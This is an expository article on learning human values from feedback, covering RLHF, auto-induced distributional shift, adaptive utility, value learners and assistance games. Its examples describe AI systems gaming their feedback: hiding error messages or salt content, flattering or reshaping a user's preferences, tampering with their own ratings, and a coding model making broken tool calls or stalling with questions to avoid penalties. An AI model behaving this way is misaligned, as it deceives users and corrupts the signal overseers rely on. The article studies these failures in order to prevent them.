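# Learning human values from feedback that depends on the agent's own actions

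## How an agent's actions shape the feedback it learns from

Learning human values from feedback means building an AI system that infers what people want from evidence they supply, such as their choices, corrections and ratings of answers. Engineers use this approach when nobody can write the goal down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. A simple scoring rule will often reward behaviour that satisfies the rule but leaves the person dissatisfied. This kind of learning differs from ordinary statistics because the learner also acts. A system that makes recommendations or answers questions partly determines what people see and judge, and over time it may also change what they like.

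### Policies, rewards and utilities

An agent is any system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, usually many times over. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses, given what it has observed. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, illustrates the idea with a thermostat whose target is 70°F. One policy it might learn is to switch the heater on whenever the room is colder than that. A reward function scores what happens, for instance with one point for every step at which the room is close to the target. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward,

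$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action.

In the theory of choice, a utility function measures how good each outcome, or each whole course of events, is for someone. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if a person's preferences meet a few conditions (they rank every pair of options, are never circular, and satisfy two more technical requirements), a single utility function can represent them, and rational choice amounts to maximising its expected value. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, objects that the preferences of people who rate AI outputs meet essentially none of these conditions. Their preferences depend on framing and can be circular on complex questions. A utility function for a real person is therefore an idealisation, though most of the formal work relies on it.

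An agent that does not know the utility function can hold probabilities over several candidates and revise them by Bayes' rule. Take an assistant that plans meals for a woman called Alice. It starts with even odds on whether she cares more about health or about taste. It also needs a human model, an assumption about how her values produce her behaviour: say that a health-minded Alice picks a salad over a burger 80% of the time, and a taste-minded Alice 30%. She picks the salad. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under it, then divides by the total:

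$$P(\text{health} \mid \text{salad}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 0.73.$$

A burger would have lowered the probability to $0.10/0.45 \approx 0.22$. Before Alice chooses, the assistant expects a salad 55% of the time and a burger 45%, and the weighted average of the two possible updated probabilities is exactly the 0.5 it began with. If the human model is right, offering her the choice can inform the assistant but will not, on average, shift its belief in either direction.

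### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Most language models in use today have gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a cruder procedure that keeps one trained score instead of a set of weighted hypotheses. It starts from a model already fine-tuned to answer requests, and it has three steps.

First, the model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. Raters compare responses instead of writing them because, as Lambert notes, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

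The second step fits a reward model, a model that predicts the score a person would give. Since people supplied choices and no scores, the fitting needs a formula that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which the probability of preferring A to B is the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

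Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points gives an estimate of who will win. An exercise in Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two responses scores of 3.0 and 1.2. With a gap of 1.8, the formula gives the higher-scoring response a probability of about 0.86 of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each choice. If the rater picked the higher-scoring response, the loss is 0.15. If she picked the other, it is 1.95, and the next adjustment moves the two scores closer together. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities.

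In the third step, reinforcement learning trains the policy to score well on the reward model, with a charge for moving away from a frozen reference model, which is usually the policy as it stood before this step. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the standard objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

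Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. The KL divergence is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior differs more, and $\beta$ sets how much each unit of divergence lowers the objective. Suppose Alice's assistant can offer one of two meal plans, with scores of 3.0 and 1.2, and the reference model offers each half the time. With $\beta = 1$, always offering the better plan gives a score of 3.0 minus a penalty of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, or 2.31. Offering it 86% of the time gives 2.46, the maximum. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy is to offer the better plan almost always.

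Engineers add the KL penalty because the reward model only approximates the person's judgment, and a policy that drifts far from the responses people compared can get high scores that no person would have given. But the penalty does not measure how a response affects its reader. Leaving one warning out of a meal plan may barely increase the penalty and still change what Alice believes about her dinner.

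The rest of the objective does not represent that effect either. In the standard set-up, as Lambert explains, prompts come from a fixed dataset and the response does not determine the next prompt. The horizon, the number of future steps whose reward counts, is one. The new model's behaviour affects later training only outside the formula, when developers gather new judgments on that behaviour and train again. Leading models now go through many such rounds. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, turns users' responses to its coding model Composer into rewards and releases a retrained version as often as every five hours. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) points out that when an agent maximises its reward function while still learning it, the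 person's feedback becomes a target of optimisation. The paper calls a learning process riggable if the agent's choice of actions can change the expected result of that process.

### Three ways to affect the feedback

Suppose Alice rates her meal plans and the assistant's next round of training uses her ratings. The assistant's actions can affect those ratings in three ways.

The assistant's actions determine which dishes Alice judges. If it proposes mostly lentils and never fish, the data contain no ratings of fish. Any learner that gathers its own data shapes its feedback in this way, and this often helps. When the reward model overrates a dish, the policy proposes it more often, Alice rates it low, and her rating corrects the reward model's error. Christiano and colleagues showed raters video clips of the current policy's behaviour, and found that gathering feedback during training improved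 performance and kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward function. Lambert reports that, for the same reason, developers prefer comparisons between responses from the model being trained, or a closely related one, to comparisons between other models' responses.

Discarding some of an agent's attempts before training does harm when the agent can score better by producing attempts that will be discarded. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor's engineers at first discarded every example with an invalid call. If, for illustration, success scores 1 and failure scores −1, a task with a 20% chance of success has an average score of −0.6, while a discarded attempt scores 0. Training therefore produced a model that made broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting broken calls as negative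 examples. They then found a subtler problem: the model put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because code it had not written could not lower its score. Researchers in this field routinely discard awkward cases. Christiano and colleagues, for example, dropped every pair of clips that a rater called incomparable. This is safe only while the policy gains nothing by producing such cases.

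The assistant's actions also affect how accurately Alice judges a case. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of what happened. In its example, an assistant tries to install software, the installation fails, and the assistant suppresses the error message. A rater who takes the lack of an error message as a sign of success prefers this to a failure with the message left visible. The paper's model keeps the logistic formula but replaces the true value of each option with the value the rater expects, given what she saw.

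The same thing can happen with Alice's meal plans. Say she must avoid salt, so that a salty plan is worth −2 to her and a low-salt plan +2. When the assistant lists the salt content, she values a salty plan at −2. When it leaves the figure out, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the plan is low in salt, and values it at $0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 2 = 1.2$. Shown two copies of the same salty plan, one with the figure and one without, she would prefer the second with probability $\sigma(3.2) \approx 0.96$, and the reward model would learn to score omission highly. This result depends on her trust, and the advantage would vanish if she took every missing figure as proof of salt.

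Flattery also distorts Alice's judgment. Suppose that just before she chooses, the assistant praises people who eat salad, and she then picks the salad 90% of the time whatever she values. Her choice now carries no information about her values. But an assistant that keeps updating with the old figures of 80% and 30% will raise its probability that she is health-minded from 0.5 to 0.73 when she picks the salad, and to about 0.68 on average across both choices.

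Finally, the assistant's actions can change what Alice wants. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a case in which Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health raises it more than encouraging good habits does. She ends up routinely eating fast food without guilt. Her high ratings are sincere and don't depend on any fact hidden from her, but she might have found this outcome horrifying when she made her first request.

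There is no sharp line between distorted judgment and changed wants. Carroll and colleagues do not separate them, because the "cognitive state" in their model covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. A rough test is whether Alice would take back her rating if she were told everything relevant. If so, the assistant had distorted her judgment; if not, her wants have changed.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

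Statisticians call a change in $P(x)$, the mix of cases $x$ that turn up, covariate shift. Concept shift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, the judgment $y$ that the same case receives. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls such shifts auto-induced when an algorithm's own behaviour causes them, and illustrates both kinds with news recommendation. An outlet that publishes inflammatory stories attracts readers with extreme views and drives away moderate readers, which changes $P(x)$. Seeing a fake story makes a given reader more inclined to believe it, which changes $P(y \mid x)$.

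Deciding which meals Alice rates is covariate shift. Changing what she wants is concept shift, because she now gives a high mark to a plan she would once have rejected. Hiding the salt is also concept shift if $x$ stands for the food itself. But it would look like harmless covariate shift to an engineer who logged only the text on Alice's screen, because plans without a salt figure would become more common while her response to any given text stayed the same.

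A change in $P(y \mid x)$ does not prove influence either. Lambert points out that preferences drift during and after labelling anyway. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits research from 2017 with showing that people's feedback depends on the learner's current policy. A trainer may praise a passable dinner from a beginner but be unimpressed by the same dinner from a system that has been doing better, even though nobody has misled her and her tastes haven't changed.

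Covariate shift is still the milder case, because Alice's judgement of each dish stays the same and more data can fill the gaps. Once the assistant's behaviour changes her judgement, more data of the same kind only record the new judgement, and a policy trained on them can raise its score by influencing Alice instead of improving the meals. Whether that influence is wrong depends on how it happens. Krueger and colleagues do not want to prevent people from changing their minds because of good arguments or evidence, and Alice might well thank an assistant that taught her to enjoy vegetables.

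Researchers have responded in four broad ways. Some treat a person's values as a fact unknown to the agent and build value learners, which are agents that assign probabilities to utility functions and update them on outcomes or on the person's behaviour. Developers of language models mostly train a reward model on human judgments and update it as the policy changes. Others redesign the agent's objective, or restrict what it can optimise, so that the agent gains nothing by influencing the feedback. A fourth group accepts that a person's values change under influence, which leaves open whether the person's earlier or later values should count. These groups disagree about what happens when the agent's model of the person is wrong, whether repeated retraining settles on the right answer, and whether trained systems learn to influence the people who rate them.

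## Agents that learn their own utility function from outcomes

Standard decision theory lets a person be unsure about the world but treats her utility function as known. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Adaptive Utility*, object that the theory lets her revise her probabilities when she gets new information, but not her utilities. In the 1970s they had proposed treating the utility function as an unknown quantity that a person learns about by experiencing the results of her choices. Ordinary behaviour fits this proposal. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, points out that a buyer who already knew how much she liked a car would have no reason to test-drive it.

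Learning one's own utility function is the simplest case of treating values as an unknown fact. The learner is also the owner of the values, so she only has to decide which experiences are worth having, without interpreting anyone else's behaviour.

### Learning by trying

Houlding represents a person's true preferences by an unknown parameter $\theta$, which he calls her state of mind. Each possible $\theta$ comes with an ordinary utility function $u(r \mid \theta)$ over outcomes $r$. The adaptive utility of an outcome is the average of these functions, weighted by her beliefs about herself:

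$$u_a(r) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\, u(r \mid \theta).$$

The agent chooses the option with the highest expected adaptive utility, notices how satisfied she is, and revises $P(\theta)$ by Bayes' rule. This differs from the standard theory only if she will choose again, since for a single choice she may as well treat her expected tastes as her real ones.

Suppose Alice knows that a plate of lentils is worth 3 to her. She has never eaten fish, and thinks it equally likely that fish is worth 10 or −5, so its adaptive utility is 2.5. For a single meal she should eat lentils. For two meals she should start with fish. If she likes it she can have it again, and if she doesn't she can go back to lentils, so her expected total is

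$$2.5 + (0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 3) = 2.5 + 6.5 = 9,$$

against 6 for lentils twice. Trying the fish costs her 0.5 at the first meal and gains her 3.5 at the second. She might care less about tomorrow's dinner than today's, but lentils would become the better opening choice only if tomorrow's counted for less than a seventh as much.

Now suppose Alice always looks just one meal ahead. She eats lentils today, which gives her no evidence about fish, so she faces the same odds tomorrow and never finds out. Over thirty meals she collects 90, while starting with fish would have given her 191 on average. The gap is large because she loses 8 only once if the result is bad, but gains 7 at every later meal if it is good.

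If the cook is unreliable, one plate may not show whether fish suits Alice. Suppose she enjoys her first plate 80% of the time if fish suits her and 20% of the time if it does not. An enjoyable plate raises the probability that fish suits her to 0.8 and the adaptive utility of fish to 7. A disappointing plate lowers that utility to −2, so she chooses lentils next. Her second meal is then worth 5 on average, and her expected total for both meals is 7.5. This is less than she would expect if one plate gave a clear answer, but more than she would get from eating lentils twice.

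The value of such evidence also falls as fewer choices remain. In one of Houlding's examples, a woman decides in each of three periods whether to keep an unreliable machine, without knowing how much its unreliability will bother her. What she learns by keeping it is worth about 0.06 in the first period, 0.04 in the second and nothing in the last, when she has no later decision to improve.

There is some evidence that people reason this way. Houlding describes a study by Erdem and Keane of detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. A model in which shoppers considered what they would learn from a purchase fit the data slightly better than one in which they chose whatever seemed best at the time. Such a small difference is weak support for a theory that is mainly about how people should choose.

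### Comparing one possible self with another

Averaging utility functions makes sense only if they share a scale, and ordinary utility functions do not. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by three does not change her preferences. Houlding gives an example with two options and two equally likely states of mind. In the first state the options are worth 2 and 4, and in the second they are worth 1 and 0. The averages are 1.5 and 2, so the second option wins. If the utilities in the second state are tripled to 3 and 0, the averages become 2.5 and 2 and the first option wins, although no preference within either state has changed.

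Alice's 10 and −5 are therefore meaningful only if she can compare being someone who loves fish with being someone who hates it. Houlding would have her consider gambles in which each prize is an outcome paired with a state of mind. The utility of eating fish as a fish-lover is the probability $p$ at which she would be indifferent between having that pair for certain and a gamble that gives the best pair with probability $p$ and the worst pair otherwise. He concedes that this is far from trivial. People can't choose their own state of mind, so they can't actually play the gamble.

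Houlding and Coolen (2011), in *Adaptive utility and trial aversion*, use the same framework to describe reluctance to try new things. Risk aversion is a dislike of not knowing which outcome one will get. Trial aversion is a dislike of options whose utility is highly uncertain, and it can apply even when Alice is sure that fish is what will arrive on her plate. Houlding's thesis defines a person as trial averse towards $r$ if

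$$u(r \mid \mathbb{E}[\theta]) > \mathbb{E}\big[u(r \mid \theta)\big],$$

which holds whenever the utility of $r$ is a strictly concave function of $\theta$, that is, when it flattens as $\theta$ rises. His example has a shopper choosing between a familiar apple, worth 1, and a banana she has never tasted. Her state of mind is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and in state 2 she likes the two fruits equally. If the banana is worth $\theta - 1$, its average is 1 and she is indifferent. If it is worth $\ln(\theta/2) + 1$, the average is 0.9 and she buys the apple. If it is worth $e^\theta - e^2 + 1$, the average is 3.7 and she buys the banana.

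However, the definition of trial aversion depends on how the states of mind are numbered. If each state is numbered by the banana's utility in it, all three functions become straight lines with no trial aversion, but the shopper's choices stay the same. Her choices depend only on the utilities and their probabilities, so trial aversion is a convenient way to describe caution, not an extra reason for it. Alice's caution about a single plate of fish comes entirely from the −5.

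### Learning by reflection

Alice can also learn about her values by thinking. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under broad conditions, free information about the world never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. A free, reliable answer to whether she likes fish, given before a single meal, would raise Alice's expected utility from 3 to 6.5. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a similar theorem for reflection on one's own values.

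They model reflection as splitting a coarsely described option into finer ones. Alice might value eating out at 5 and staying in at 4, and then notice that "eating out" covers both a quiet restaurant and a noisy one. The theorem needs two conditions. Her present value for the coarse option must equal the value she expects to give it, on average, after reflection, and she must think it possible that the finer options differ in value. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the values she will give the finer options, and $q$ is the probability of the first given that she eats out, then

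$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(u_1, u_2)\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[q u_1 + (1-q) u_2\big] = U(\text{eating out}).$$

Suppose she expects one restaurant to be worth 8 to her and the other 2, but cannot yet say which, and without further thought would be equally likely to end up in either. Choosing without reflection is worth 5 on average, and reflection would let her pick the one worth 8, so she should be willing to put up to 3 units of time and effort into it. London and Mohseni show that when each further round of reflection brings a smaller gain, she should continue as long as the expected gain from the next round exceeds the time and effort it takes.

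The gain comes from being able to choose among the finer options. Alice can choose her restaurant but not whether fish is worth 10 or −5 to her, and trying fish is worthwhile only because she can go back to lentils. If a friend had already booked the table, learning that she prefers quiet would not improve her evening.

Reflection can also help when two people disagree. London and Mohseni imagine an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. When they consider why they want it, they find that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker the rind, so each can have what matters most. London and Mohseni prove that in a standard bargaining model, both parties gain on average from discovering such separate parts, provided that they may weigh the parts differently. A particular pair could still find that they both want the rind.

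The theorem's first condition excludes many cases. For example, if Alice expects an evening with a persuasive friend to make her like eating out more, the value she places on it now does not equal the value she expects to place on it later. London and Mohseni set such cases aside and limit their theorem to people who spell out commitments they already have, rather than people whose preferences are transformed by an experience.

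### When eating alters the taste

Adaptive utility rests on a similar assumption. Houlding assumes that a person's true tastes are fixed and only her beliefs about them change. He criticises Cyert and DeGroot for applying the idea to cases it doesn't fit. They used it to explain the Allais paradox, in which people choose between lotteries in a way that fits no single utility function. He replies that this would require people to learn about their tastes merely from being offered the lotteries. They also used it to explain fashions, which he thinks more likely to reflect real changes in what people like.

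Suppose everyone dislikes a first plate of fish, which is worth −5, but eating it creates a taste that makes each later plate worth 10. A plate of lentils is always worth 3. Over two meals, fish gives $-5 + 10 = 5$ and lentils give 6. Over three meals, fish gives 15 and lentils give 9, so fish is better for Alice if we count the taste she would acquire. By her present taste, three plates of fish are worth −15, so lentils are better. Bayes' rule can't settle which total to use, because nothing in the example is uncertain, so someone has to decide which of Alice's tastes counts.

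Alice also can't easily tell which kind of case she is in. If she enjoys her second plate, she may have discovered a taste she already had or acquired a new one. A commenter on *We don't know our own values, but reward bridges the is-ought*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, raises the same doubt about escamoles, a dish of ant larvae. Trying them would show him what they are like to eat, but he sees no clear answer to whether he had always liked them.

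### From rewards to a value learner

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) uses uncertainty about utilities to design an artificial agent. It compares three kinds of agent, which differ in how they score a history $h$, the full record of the agent's actions and observations up to its horizon. Each agent estimates $P(h \mid h_{<t}, a)$, the probability of $h$ given the history so far, $h_{<t}$, and an action $a$ the agent might take now.

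A reward maximiser adds up the rewards in each history:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid h_{<t}, a) \sum_{k \ge t} r_k(h).$$

The agent receives its rewards as part of its observations. Suppose Alice's meal-planning assistant receives her ratings as rewards, and its best dinners average 4 stars out of 5. If it can enter the ratings itself, it can expect 5 every time. Its developers meant the stars to stand for good dinners, but the formula includes only the stars, so the assistant does better by entering its own ratings than by planning better dinners. Dewey concludes that advanced agents of this kind will often pursue goals that conflict with people's. His argument covers agents that plan to obtain reward. Training that uses rewards to reinforce behaviour does not necessarily produce such an agent, so his conclusion does not automatically apply to every system trained with rewards.

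An observation-utility maximiser replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function $U(h)$ over the whole history:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid h_{<t}, a)\, U(h).$$

The developers could now give a low score to any history in which the assistant enters its own ratings, and the assistant would foresee that score and leave the ratings alone. But the developers would have to write down a utility function that captures everything Alice cares about, which is the task that learning was supposed to spare them. Knowing that an agent maximizes a utility function over histories also tells us nothing about how it will behave, because any agent can be described this way. The function only has to give a score of 1 to the histories in which the agent acts as it would have acted anyway and 0 to all others.

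The value learner does not need a finished utility function. It considers many candidates and weights each by its probability given the history:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid h_{<t}, a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h).$$

For every history that might follow an action, the agent works out which utility functions the evidence in that history would support, averages the scores those functions give the history, and weights the result by the history's probability. For example, if Alice starts with fish, there is an even chance that she likes it and has it for both dinners. The utility function supported by that evidence scores this history at 20. If she dislikes it, she returns to lentils for the second dinner, and the history scores $-5 + 3 = -2$. The average is 9, as before.

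The agent judges each history by the beliefs about utility it would hold at the end of that history, not by its current beliefs. *Value learners and wireheading*, a LessWrong post, explains why with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but does not know whether the customer is at home or at work. Suppose the right address scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and checking where the customer is lowers the score by 0.1. If the drone scored the future using its current even odds, either address would be worth 0.5 whatever it learned, so checking would only reduce its score to 0.4. If it uses the odds it will hold after checking, checking is worth 0.9, so it checks.

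The post argues that judging actions by future values does not allow wireheading in the traditional sense, where an agent seizes control of its own reward signal, though it may seem to invite the agent to give itself values that are easy to satisfy. The update is a rule inside the calculation, not a stored number that the agent could overwrite. If the assistant tampered with its memory, the history would include the tampering, and $P(U \mid h)$ would determine whether it counted as evidence. This protection depends on how good the rule is, and *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) warns that an agent's existing values can affect how likely it is to manipulate the learning process.

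### Where the probabilities come from

Dewey's agent can learn any utility function, provided that its designers specify what counts as evidence about that function, which the formula does not do. Alice can tell whether she likes fish from her own enjoyment, but a machine observes only that she left half the plate. One rule for $P(U \mid h)$ might treat this as a sign that she dislikes fish, and another as a sign that the portion was too large. Agents with these two rules could watch the same thousand dinners, update without error, and end up pursuing different goals. More observations would not settle which rule is right, because each agent uses its rule to interpret them.

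Designers could instead label some outcomes as good or bad and let the agent generalise. Soares discusses open problems with this approach in *The Value Learning Problem*. One difficulty is that different utility functions can fit the same labels. If every dinner that Alice labels good is both healthy and home-cooked, a utility function that rewards health and one that rewards home cooking fit the labels equally well. The agent has no basis for choosing between them until it encounters a healthy takeaway. The designers also face Houlding's problem of scale, because the formula averages over utility functions. If they triple every utility in one candidate function, the agent may choose differently even though its beliefs about Alice are the same.

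In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal reinforcement learner, to utility functions over whole histories. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history and then stop. The missing probability can be read as the agent's chance of dying, but Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is equally natural to read it as total ignorance about what comes next. The interpretation matters because the utility function must assign some value to these unfinished histories.

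Such work can make the calculation more precise, but it gives no reason to treat any observation as evidence that an outcome is good. One way to provide that reason is to have the agent learn from a person who already holds the values, using a model of how those values lead her to act.

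## Assistance games: treating the person's behaviour as evidence

In an assistance game, a person and an agent share one reward function that only the person knows at the start. The agent treats what she does as evidence about that function, and it has to help her while it is still learning. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed the formal version in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to repair two faults in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. The first is that the robot can adopt the person's reward as its own, so that after watching her make coffee every morning it tries to get coffee for itself instead of for her. The second is that the older methods assume she acts efficiently, as if she were alone, when she might do better to slow down and teach. In an assistance game, the robot's objective is always the person's reward,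 even while it is uncertain what that reward is.

One reason to build agents this way is that designers leave things out when they describe a person's preferences. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed but incomplete description of someone's preferences reduces her utility by an arbitrarily large amount. An agent that remains unsure what she wants has a reason to keep consulting her, and it gains nothing by fooling her. When Alice's assistant left the salt content out of a meal plan, her rating went up, and in RLHF the assistant's score would have gone up too. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the dinner is worth to her, so the salty plan is worth −2 whatever she believes about it.

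### The formal game

The game has a set of world states $S$, a set of actions $A^H$ for the person and another, $A^R$, for the agent. It also has a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters, each of which describes one thing the person might want. Chance draws a starting state and a value of $\theta$ from a distribution that both players know, and only the person sees $\theta$. At every step both players act, see each other's actions and receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The world then moves to a new state that depends on the old one and on both actions. A pair of policies is worth

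$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_H, \pi_R}\big[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the shared reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The person's policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ can depend on $\theta$. The agent's policy can depend only on the history of states and actions it has seen.

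Now hold the person's policy fixed. From the agent's side she becomes part of the environment, and the game turns into a planning problem for one player in which part of the state, $\theta$, stays hidden. The technical name is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent starts with probabilities $b(\theta)$ and revises them each time she acts:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) = \frac{b_t(\theta)\, \pi_H(a^H_t \mid s_t, \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} b_t(\theta')\, \pi_H(a^H_t \mid s_t, \theta')}.$$

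This is Bayes' rule with the person's policy as the human model. It provides a rule for what counts as evidence about the utility function, which Dewey's value learner lacked. The definition also assumes that the person knows $\theta$ from the start and that nothing either player does can change it. The first assumption rules out someone who is still finding out what she likes, like Alice with her first plate of fish.

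### When to ask

Suppose Alice wants her assistant to build either a desk or a bookcase, and it considers the two equally likely. The right build scores 10, the wrong one scores −10, and asking her subtracts 1 because it interrupts her. Guessing has an expected score of $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 10 = 0$, while asking and then building what she names scores $10 - 1 = 9$. The designers don't need to add a reward for asking, because asking already raises the expected score by leading to a better build.

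The assistant can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking. If it gives probability $p$ to the likelier project, building at once is worth $20p - 10$, which exceeds the 9 from asking only when $p$ is above 0.95. Suppose Alice has begun to fetch boards, and each one is long 90% of the time if she wants a bookcase and 30% of the time if she wants a desk. After one long board, the probability of a bookcase is 0.75, and building at once is worth 5. After two, it is 0.9 and building is worth 8, so asking is still better. After three, it is about 0.96 and building is worth 9.3, so the assistant should build the bookcase.

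The assistant also has a reason to ask neutrally. If it asks "You'd like the desk, wouldn't you?" and Alice agrees out of politeness whatever she wants, it loses 1 for asking and learns nothing. The leading question is therefore worth −1, while the neutral one is worth 9. The assistant has this reason only if its human model includes her politeness. If it took every yes at face value, it would expect 9 from either question.

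Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that RLHF discourages clarifying questions because its objective is a highly rated response in a single turn. If a rater scored each of the assistant's messages only by what it achieved on its own, the question would get −1 and a guess would get 0 on average, because the 10 points that Alice's answer makes possible come one message later. A thoughtful rater might look ahead and favour the question anyway, but the result would then depend on her foresight. The opposite error is also possible. Cursor's coding model learned to ask questions to put off risky edits, whereas in an assistance game the assistant would earn no reward for putting off the desk.

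### One policy or two stages

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) contrasts assistance with the more common practice of first learning a reward function and then optimising it. It argues for a single policy that both learns and acts, because such a policy can account for what it will learn later.

Suppose Alice is out until evening and the assistant cannot reach her. The desk and the bookcase both need sanded boards, but they need different cuts. A single policy can sand the boards now and ask her which project she wants when she returns, before making any cuts. A two-stage system must either wait until it has learned her reward function or optimise its present estimate, under which both projects are worth 0. A single policy also avoids questions that may turn out not to matter. If Alice's taste in drawer handles matters only for a desk, asking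 about handles at the outset reduces the reward by 1, while asking only once she has chosen the desk reduces it by 0.5 on average.

Developers can alternate the two stages, as companies do when they retrain their models on fresh feedback. Within each stage, though, the system still does not account for what it could learn in the next. A single policy loses its advantage when no more evidence can arrive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent left to work alone after a period of teaching should maximise its average estimate of the reward, as a two-stage system would.

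Shah's *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* shows that an agent can learn what people want without watching them act, from the state of the place where they live, because they have already arranged it to suit themselves. If Alice's workbench is covered with healthy seedlings, somebody has been watering them, so the assistant should not clear them off to make room for timber. An agent that relies on this evidence alone is too conservative, because it treats the room as close to ideal and any change as a loss. Shah therefore uses the evidence to form the agent's starting belief in a model where only the person knows the reward, and the agent can revise that belief through later interaction.

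### When the person teaches

So far Alice's policy has been fixed, but in the full game she also chooses how to behave. The two players share a reward, so she gains whenever the agent understands her better, and she may accept a worse result now to make her wishes clearer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an office-supplies example. A person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches and then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1 - \theta$, and the robot starts by treating every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If $\theta = 0.49$, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. If she considered only her own output, she would make two staples. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples, probably by a wide margin, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one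 of each, and the robot takes this as a sign that she values the two about equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

Her best policy is the one with the highest total value. If she makes two staples, the robot makes 90 more, for a total value of $92(1 - \theta)$. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 more of each, for a total value of 51. She should therefore start making one of each when $\theta$ rises above $41/92 \approx 0.45$ and, by symmetry, stop at $51/92 \approx 0.55$. A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

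In a larger test with simulated people, a demonstrator first steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to find the most rewarding squares on its own. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A teaching demonstrator visited every area of high reward. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did significantly better after the teaching demonstrations.

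Finding the best pair of policies takes a lot of computation in all but small games. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the problem to a POMDP whose hidden states are the combinations of world state and $\theta$, and prove that the players need to track only the current state and the robot's beliefs. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the person already knows the reward to reduce the computation for an exact solution by an exponential factor. Its method also drops the assumption that she acts rationally.

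Making the game easier to compute does not help the person and robot agree on what her actions mean. The best pair of policies depends on their settling their strategies before she learns $\theta$, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality". Only a robot that expects to be taught will take her choice of one paperclip and one staple to mean that she values the two about equally. Hadfield-Menell's later dissertation finds that when people's actions serve purely as messages, the pair can learn as fast as possible if the robot decodes them correctly, but can do arbitrarily badly if it does not.

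### A house-building assistant

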